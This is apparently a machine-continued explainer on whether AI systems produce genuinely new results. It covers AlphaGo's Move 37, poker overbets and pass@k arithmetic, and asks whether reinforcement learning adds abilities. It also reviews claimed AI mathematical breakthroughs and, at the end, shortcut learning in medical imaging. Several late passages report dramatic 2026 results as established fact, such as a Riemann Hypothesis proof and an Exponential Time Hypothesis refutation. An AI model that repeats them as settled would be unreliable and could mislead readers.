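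The policy network first learned to predict human moves. Its training data consisted of 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, according to a set of *AlphaGo tutorial slides*. The network's probability for a move therefore estimated how likely such a player was to choose it. The usual figure for Move 37 is about one in 10,000, given in Envisioning's *Move 37* and in an online demonstration, *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*. Both are secondary accounts, so the figure is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as a measurement.

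AlphaGo did not simply play the policy network's favourite. It explored possible continuations of the game, and at each step the search followed the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability, $N$ is the number of times the search has passed through the position, $n(a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to. The evaluations came from the value network and from quick simulated games.

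A low probability from the policy network delays a move but doesn't exclude it. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and that the leading move's total is 0.1 above the starting evaluation of a move the search has not yet tried. If the untried move has a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 100 passes, because 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If its probability is one in 10,000, that takes about a million passes. After the first trial, if the positions beyond the move look good, $Q(a)$ stays high and the search returns to it more often. AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most.

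The figure of one in 10,000 was thus an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move. AlphaGo's value network separately estimated whether the move was good, and it had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, so it looked like a mistake at first. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, paused when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers an hour or two of uncertainty about AlphaGo's plan. Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*. The essay also lists several places where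 chance entered AlphaGo's training, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might have played elsewhere.

AlphaGo won the game, but that alone doesn't prove the move was right, since a strong player can win despite a poor move. Professionals had good reason to be sceptical of such moves but have since come to regard them as reasonable, which is better evidence.

### Bets that only weak players made

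The poker program Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017, partly by making bets they would not have made. Noam Brown, who led its development, explains in the same collection that players size their bets relative to the pot, the money already staked. With $100 in the pot, a professional might bet $25 to $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

In poker, an overbet is a bet larger than the pot. Many strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with weak players, who went all in for no good reason. They were in effect judging the bet by the people who usually made it. But an overbet can work well if a player makes it with the right mixture of very strong hands and bluffs. An opponent with the second-best possible hand then faces a hard decision, because calling wins against the bluffs but loses a lot of money against the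 strong hands.

At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. In an ordinary match, they would have seen perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost. Brown says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

Experts sometimes have a sound reason to avoid a choice that gives better results on average. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players can't talk to each other. As Germany, which usually relies on armies, it built an early navy and left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related program, says that this was extremely effective and that he could probably raise his own average by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he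 would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus optimized for the best average result, while Zijlstra also wants consistent results. Whether an improbable output is right can depend on which of these the user cares about.

### Many attempts and one good check

AlphaGo pairs a proposer, which gives some probability to a wide range of options, with a verifier, which picks out the good ones. The value network is a weak verifier because it only estimates who will win. Test suites in programming and proof checkers in mathematics can often check an output more conclusively, and then even a proposer that is nearly always wrong can be useful.

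The arithmetic is the same as for a tester's rare failures. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and $k$ at 300, $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.049, so the chance is 95%. The number of attempts needed grows as $p$ shrinks:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one right answer |
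|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate over many problems can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each problem in one half of a set and never solves any in the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of the problems.

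The right answer must also be picked out from the 300. Drawing one at random brings the chance back down to 1%. Taking the most common answer is often worse, because an answer that appears three times will usually be outnumbered by a more common mistake. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a correct sample can be missed through voting in this way, or through a verifier that picks the wrong candidate.

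Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 1% of being right, the verifier will accept about three right answers and three wrong ones in 300 attempts, so about half the accepted answers are right. If $p$ is one in 10,000, it will accept about 100 wrong answers for every right one. More attempts don't improve that ratio. To keep accepted answers equally reliable as $p$ falls, the verifier has to accept a smaller share of the wrong ones.

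FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, checked its outputs very strictly. It worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can place on a certain kind of grid without any three forming a line. Finding a large set is hard, but a computer can easily check whether a proposed set breaks the rule. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind used a large language model* describes how the researchers wrote a Python program and left out the lines that would solve the problem. Codey, a language model for code, suggested the missing lines, and a second program scored each suggestion. The system returned the best ones to Codey to build on in the next round, even if they were not yet correct.

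After a few days and a couple of million suggestions from Codey, most of which the researchers discarded, FunSearch found code that produced a correct, previously unknown solution. Alhussein Fawzi, who worked on the project, said the team had hypotheses about why the method worked but didn't know exactly why.

The formula for independent attempts doesn't describe FunSearch well, because each round built on the best results of the previous one. RareTrap also builds on earlier results, using milder failures to reach severe ones. FunSearch's results also came as code that builds the set, and Fawzi says such code is often clearer than the solution itself.

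### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers also use verifiers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This method produced much of the progress in models that reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1. Researchers disagree about whether the method gives a model new abilities or only does what they call sharpening, which is raising the probability of correct answers the model could already produce but rarely did.

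Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On a test called Minerva, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9% at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

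A correct answer can be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25. For only two problems, they also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model, and found them as probable as the answers the original tended to give. In a separate comparison, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model outperformed its starting point at every number of attempts, $k$.

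The best-known reply is ProRL, a recipe with much longer training and more varied tasks, whose developers claim that it widens the range of problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whose eight authors had also worked on ProRL, tested two ProRL models with up to thousands of attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's progress levels off after 3,000 training steps, and resumes when the attempts per problem are raised from 16 to 512.

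Work from 2026 has mostly found both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, failed on 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, though it had not tried ProRL's training recipe.

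*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, can hide new abilities. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, within about one part in $10^{15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise its pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on solutions the model already favours, and rare correct answers elsewhere can disappear.

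Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times out of 256. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of them but stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems. Luck could explain part of this. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may then solve it in the next batch without having improved. In a second experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the original model's on difficult tests. This result is more convincing because chance gains and losses would tend to cancel out in that total.

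Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found that it improved both with one attempt per problem and with 256 (pass@256). They still call this improvement sharpening, because the original model already solved nearly all the problems given enough attempts. Simple tests of the model's activations also detected reasoning errors about equally well throughout. However, a rise in pass@256 would count as expansion by the measure Yue and colleagues used.

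| Test | One attempt, before and after training | Many attempts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring puzzles (Wu and colleagues) | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Leg-counting puzzles (Wu and colleagues) | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| AIME 2025, GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | 7.4%, 10.8% | 53.3%, 46.7% (256 attempts) |
| AIME 2025, training weighted towards unsolved problems (Chen and colleagues) | 7.4%, 9.9% | 53.3%, 63.3% (256 attempts) |
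| GSM8K (Bangera and Gupta) | 58.0%, 61.3% | 94.5%, 96.9% (256 attempts) |

AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain in the fourth row amounts to three problems.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Softmax gives every token some probability, so as Wu and colleagues note, training can't make an impossible answer possible. It can only make an answer more likely, starting from a probability so low that nobody would find the answer by sampling. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the original model gets. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a vision-language model that solved no two-turn mazes before training, even with 512 attempts, and solved them about 10% of the time afterward. The paper infers that the original model contained no valid solutions. For a single maze, though, 512 failures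 are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can also become able to solve long problems by getting more reliable at small steps. If a problem has 40 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

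Reinforcement learning does need something to start from. GRPO scores attempt $i$ in a group by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and the failures score about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the original model never solved, and none of them worked. All four worked on an easier version that the original model solved about 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid zero scores when every attempt fails by giving failed attempts a negative reward, so training lowers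 the probability of those answers and raises the probability of others.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by using a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it briefly on worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplied reasoning that the models had lacked, the gain didn't come from rewards alone.

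On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, though it also adds some solutions and loses others. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that longer or better-ordered training can go further, but builds new strategies only from skills the original model has. These experiments mostly used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the balance could differ in the largest commercial systems.

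### Do trained models only interpolate?

A broader claim is that trained models can only interpolate, which means producing outputs that lie between examples in their training data. This is clear for numbers. For example, a model that has seen ice cream sales at 20 and 30 degrees is interpolating when it forecasts sales at 25. It is much less clear what lies "between" two Go games or two proofs. If interpolating includes any recombination of the training data, the claim can't be wrong, because any sentence recombines words from the training text. The claim can be tested if it means that models fail whenever a task needs a structure that the examples don't contain.

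Language models give mixed results on that version. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with new arrangements of operations. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models could learn to chain three to five sub-problems, but only if earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the models could solve each sub-problem separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems that required a different strategy from the one in training stayed near zero in most settings.

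The game programs are harder to reconcile with the claim. AlphaGo's policy network did behave as the claim predicts, since it had learned from human games and rated an unusual move as very unlikely. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. Silver recounts that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. Even if AlphaGo Zero was interpolating between the games it had played against itself, a system that generates its own examples can keep adding new ones, so interpolation would no longer limit it to what people already knew.

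Self-play in Go also avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. The scoring rules AlphaGo used don't allow ties, so one side won every game it played against itself, and there was always a win to reinforce. When a language model fails all eight attempts at a hard problem, there is no success to reinforce. This may explain why reinforcement learning went so far beyond human practice in Go, while in studies of language models it mostly makes answers the model could already produce more likely.

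FunSearch shows that a system can produce a new result even if the model proposing candidates only interpolates from its training data. Every line that Codey wrote may have been a variation on code in that data. The scoring program selected the variations that gave larger sets, without reference to the training code. Dharna and colleagues conclude from cases like AlphaGo that reward-driven systems can create new knowledge. Their collection consists of surprising stories, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

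By the pass@k measure, Move 37 was already within reach of AlphaGo's policy network, which imitated human players. If the network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000, about 30,000 samples would have had a 95% chance of including it. But anyone could have listed the move, because a Go board has only 361 points. AlphaGo's search and value network supplied the missing reason to choose it over the others.

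## Have models produced results that experts had ruled out?

Go professionals thought that moves like Move 37 were bad, but not impossible. Scientists and mathematicians sometimes hold a stronger belief, that nothing of a certain kind can exist. Some base this on an argument, others on decades of failed attempts to find an example. A single example would disprove the belief, so a system that tries many options can overturn it if someone can check what the system finds.

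### A tenth dimension

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties stay linked even when they are far apart. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Krenn uses colour to explain the dimensions of entanglement. If a pair has two-dimensional entanglement, its photons are both red or both green. Three-dimensional entanglement adds a third possibility, that both are blue.

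The program contained a description of how each device in Krenn's laboratory, such as a laser or a beam splitter, changes light. It combined virtual devices at random, computed the resulting quantum state, and reported the state if all its photons were maximally entangled. It reused any set-up with an interesting result as a building block in later attempts.

For one search, Krenn allowed two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible colours. Each of the first pair's three colours could be combined with any of the second pair's, so he took 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions as the absolute limit. When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

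Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand how the design worked. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, one crystal produces all four photons, but which one is undetermined because the two possibilities are in superposition. The design also lines up the photons' paths so that they seem to have passed through both crystals. The choice of crystal becomes another property that can be entangled, which is not counted in the product 3 × 3.

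Krenn had calculated the limit of nine correctly, but from a wrong assumption. The limit was his own working estimate, so the program's result contradicted one specialist rather than an established theorem. The result required no new physics, because the program had computed the state from the known behaviour of each device.

Leonard Mandel's group had already used part of the trick in a 1991 experiment that Krenn hadn't heard of, although by his account nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn's team extended the method to many other cases by hand and published it in 2017 as *Entanglement by Path Identity*. Krenn says that none of the co-authors invented the paper's theoretical idea, and that they only analysed the computer's output.

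The team then counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked the numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that they also appear in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. They count the ways to schedule a tournament for two, four, six and eight players in which everyone plays everyone else once and nobody sits out a round, ignoring the order of the rounds. Physicists can now translate a question about photons into one about graphs, answer it there, and translate the answer back. Krenn says that people have made several further discoveries this way, and that experimenters have observed some of the predicted effects.

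### Gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict how particles interact, physicists compute a number called an amplitude for each possible outcome and derive the outcome's probability from it. If the amplitude is zero, the outcome never happens. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* explains that physicists sometimes presumed that one kind of gluon amplitude could not exist. Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara thought otherwise. Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for these amplitudes, but the three could not simplify it, even with an earlier version of ChatGPT.

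Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, invited him to try a hard problem on the company's newer models. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They released it in 2026 as a preprint, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*.

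The models contradicted a common presumption that the physicists who consulted them already doubted. Strominger's group suspected that the amplitudes existed but lacked a simple formula and a proof. Strominger says the group might have found the necessary trick the next day, or never.

The proposer and the first verifier were both language models, so the week of checking by hand is important evidence. However, the paper's own authors did that checking, and two of them worked for OpenAI. The paper is also a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed, so its claim has less outside support than its title might suggest.

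### Points at unit distance

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart if you place $n$ points anywhere on a flat surface. A square grid with a spacing of one unit is a reasonable first attempt. Each point away from the edge has four others at unit distance, and each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about $2n$ such pairs.

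A finer grid does better. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, points five steps apart along a row are at unit distance. So are points separated by three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². The best spacings correspond to whole numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways:

| Grid spacing | Sums of two squares | Others at unit distance from a point | Pairs, if the grid is large |
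|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 = 1² + 0² | 4 | About 2n |
| 1/5 | 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4² | 12 | About 6n |
| 1/√65 | 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² | 16 | About 8n |
| 1/√1105 | 1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24² | 32 | About 16n |

With a good spacing for each $n$, the number of pairs grows roughly as

$$n^{\,1 + c/\log\log n}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Tech Jacks Solutions gives this as the rate that mathematicians long assumed to be the best possible. The term $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent gets ever closer to 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In ScienceAlert, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a general feeling that he was probably right.

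In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a positive number that stays the same as $n$ grows. Days later, the mathematician Will Sawin used the same reasoning to get a better result, with $\delta = 0.014$. At that rate, the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. Sawin's arrangements reportedly start to give an improvement at around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points, according to Lee, so nobody could have found them by drawing points or searching small cases on a computer.

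The proof used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Mathematicians already had these tools, but applying them to this problem appears to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that many of the ideas were in the literature and that an expert would have needed at most a hint to look those up. He also wrote that he would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it.

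If the ideas were available, someone might have found the counterexample earlier. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks belief in the conjecture probably limited people's progress. A mathematician who expects a statement to be true will mostly try to prove it, since years spent looking for a counterexample would probably be wasted. A failed attempt by a model wastes much less of a mathematician's time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos later solved the problem too, often by a different route. By then, though, Anthropic's team knew the conjecture was false, which mathematicians had not known when they worked on it.

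OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians before announcing it, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper. Thomas Bloom, one of its nine authors, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He wrote that people still play a vital role in digesting and improving such a proof. Experts now accept that the conjecture is false, but no one knows exactly how fast the largest number of pairs grows.

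In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to a second conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a function made of polynomials passes a certain test, another function made of polynomials can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

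### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The claims about the Exponential Time Hypothesis are harder to check than a single counterexample. They concern how long a computer needs to solve a certain kind of puzzle. Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* illustrates the puzzle with a party whose guests set conditions. For example, Uncle Eduard won't come if Uncle Oskar does, and Sofia will come only if Valter does. The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. Ten possible guests give 1,024 lists, and 266 give more lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

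In the standard version, 3-SAT, each rule lists up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. One rule might be "Eduard comes, or Oskar stays away, or Sofia comes". The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999, is that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of guests. In symbols, for some constant $c > 0$, no method can solve every puzzle with $n$ guests in about $2^{cn}$ steps.

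The hypothesis doesn't mean that a computer has to try every list. A method that took $1.3^n$ steps would be far faster than trying all $2^n$ lists, but its running time would still grow exponentially. To refute the hypothesis, somebody has to find methods for which the growth is slower than every exponential. The last column here is an invented example of such growth, and isn't the speed that either company claims:

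| Possible guests | Every list, 2ⁿ | Faster but exponential, 1.3ⁿ | Subexponential, 2^√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1,024 |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁴⁵ | About 1 million |

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. According to Enter.co, the algorithm also counts a puzzle's solutions. Its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which asks if every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. A few hours later, Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies said their models had reached the proof on 16 October.

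Most researchers had treated the hypothesis as true, but some had not. Paturi told the news agency AFP that he was surprised, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers rely on the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Many such papers prove that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, those proofs remain valid but no longer give any reason to think the other problem is hard.

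Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI says its check came one day after the model found the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly slower running time than OpenAI's paper does. The slower time is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

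Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the statement means what the announcement claims. For this result, they need to check that the file defines 3-SAT and running time in the usual way, because a mistake in a definition could produce a valid proof of a different statement.

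Two companies' models reached nearly the same proof, but their agreement adds less support than it may seem to. Parikh's census of one-word answers showed that models from different developers often give the same answer even when nothing favours it. If both proofs contained the same mistake in a definition, their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are leading an independent review. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all the raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference on the result. OpenAI had chosen the three reviewers itself, a practice that a mathematicians' advisory group had recommended against the day before. Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking.

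By late October, no person had gone through all the material. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), from 7 November, describes the result as still awaiting judgement, and the reviewers do not appear to have announced a verdict by December. The Lean checks make an error in the reasoning unlikely, but the refutation remains a claim by two companies until the review is complete.

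A more recent result had stronger outside support. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations from the Lean community certified both the formal statement and the proof a day later, using several independent proof checkers. Nobody had ruled out the Riemann Hypothesis, so the result doesn't reverse expert opinion, but it shows that outsiders can check a very long formal proof within a day.

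### A limit on every algorithm

Another claim, about the time needed to multiply two square grids of numbers (matrices), contradicts a belief that many computer scientists held with great confidence. The textbook method for $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and by 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.37. The exponent can't be less than 2, since the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers.

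The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the best possible exponent was 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument either way. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a paper claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, grids with 10,000 rows would take about 100 million operations with an exponent of 2 and about a billion with 2.25.

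The new claim is that no matrix multiplication algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, can do better than 9/4. An example can refute a claim of impossibility but can't establish one, so this claim depends entirely on its proof. The proof is by contradiction. Faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to check several lists for repeated entries with fewer operations than a known minimum.

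The Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper also allows division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). OpenAI had announced no independent expert check when the paper appeared. In *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Kasanmascheff reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2. If both claims are about the same kind of calculation, at least one is wrong.

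Aaronson now assumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have a record of backing up their claims with Lean. This is reasonable, especially for someone who can't read every proof, but the companies' record can't replace checking the particular statement that a Lean file proves.

### New to whom?

A result can also surprise experts because they haven't read the paper that contains it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI manager, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Many readers took this to mean the model had produced new proofs.

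The Decoder reports that Bloom, whose website listed the problems, corrected the claim. "Open" on his site means that he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared. Bloom later helped check the unit distance proof, which makes his support for that result more convincing.

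The ten solutions were new to the user, who hadn't known about them, but not new to the field, because they had already been published. GPT-5's work was described incorrectly, but its answers were still useful, because mathematicians can easily miss a solution when papers on the same problem use different terms. Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, regards this kind of literature search as one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics.

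A new result can also rely on an old one. Before he joined OpenAI, Lupsasca was stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, which are the spinning remains of stars. According to the Harvard Gazette, ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes with a formula from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s, though the final answer contained a typo. Lupsasca hadn't known that this formula would solve his equation.

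It therefore helps to ask separately which parts of a result existed before and which did not:

| Result | What people already had | What the system added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | Published solutions | A list of where to find them |
| Pulsar equation | A formula from the 1950s | Its use in this equation |
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Mandel's technique from 1991 | Its use to entangle more complex states |
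| Gluon amplitudes | A complicated expression and a suspicion that it wasn't zero | A simple answer and a proof |
| Unit distances | Tools from algebraic number theory | A counterexample that nobody had found |

There is good reason to think that Krenn's program made the rediscovery independently. It had a list of optical devices but no physics papers, so it could not have copied Mandel's experiment. Independence is harder to establish for a language model, which may have trained on the relevant paper or found it with a search tool.

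People can also arrive at an idea after a model has produced it. The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, generated hundreds of them in a week. One proposed tracking a model's complexity during training to study "grokking", in which a model suddenly begins to do well on new examples after long training. Dharna and colleagues report that a human researcher independently published essentially the same idea months later, with more depth and better execution. Producing the idea first had little practical value here because nobody had picked it out from the hundreds of others and developed it.

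An unpublished result can also be already known to someone. Suppose a laboratory has studied an enzyme for years without publishing anything, then gives a language model its notes and asks what the enzyme does. If the model answers correctly, the answer would seem new to the field because a literature search would find no earlier account of it, even if the notes already contained most of it. Reviewers could tell how much the model added only if they had a record of what the laboratory gave it and when.

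## When a model predicts from something people cannot see, is the pattern real?

A doctor who doubts a model's reading of a heart trace can't check it step by step, as a mathematician can check a proof, because the model gives only a number. The usual evidence for the number is that the model predicts well on cases it did not train on. This makes luck and memorization unlikely, but it doesn't show what the prediction depends on.

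### Shortcuts

Suppose a chest hospital and a village practice each contribute X-rays of 1,000 patients to a dataset. Pneumonia is present in 900 of the hospital's patients and 100 of the practice's. The hospital's technicians place a metal letter L in the corner of each X-ray, and the practice's don't. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever the letter is there will be right 90% of the time without using the lungs, and it will do just as well on new X-rays from the same two places. At another hospital that puts the letter on every X-ray, the model would diagnose every patient with pneumonia.

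The letter is a shortcut, like the number of decimal places in the example of the chemist's compounds. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists real examples. Models have used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although a drain treats that condition, so they were partly recognizing patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted the hip fracture labels perfectly. *RoentMod* adds that models can estimate age, sex and body size from an X-ray, which gives them a shortcut to any disease that is more common in, say, older people. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes that pneumonia models' performance varied substantially between hospital systems, and that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on things other than the disease.

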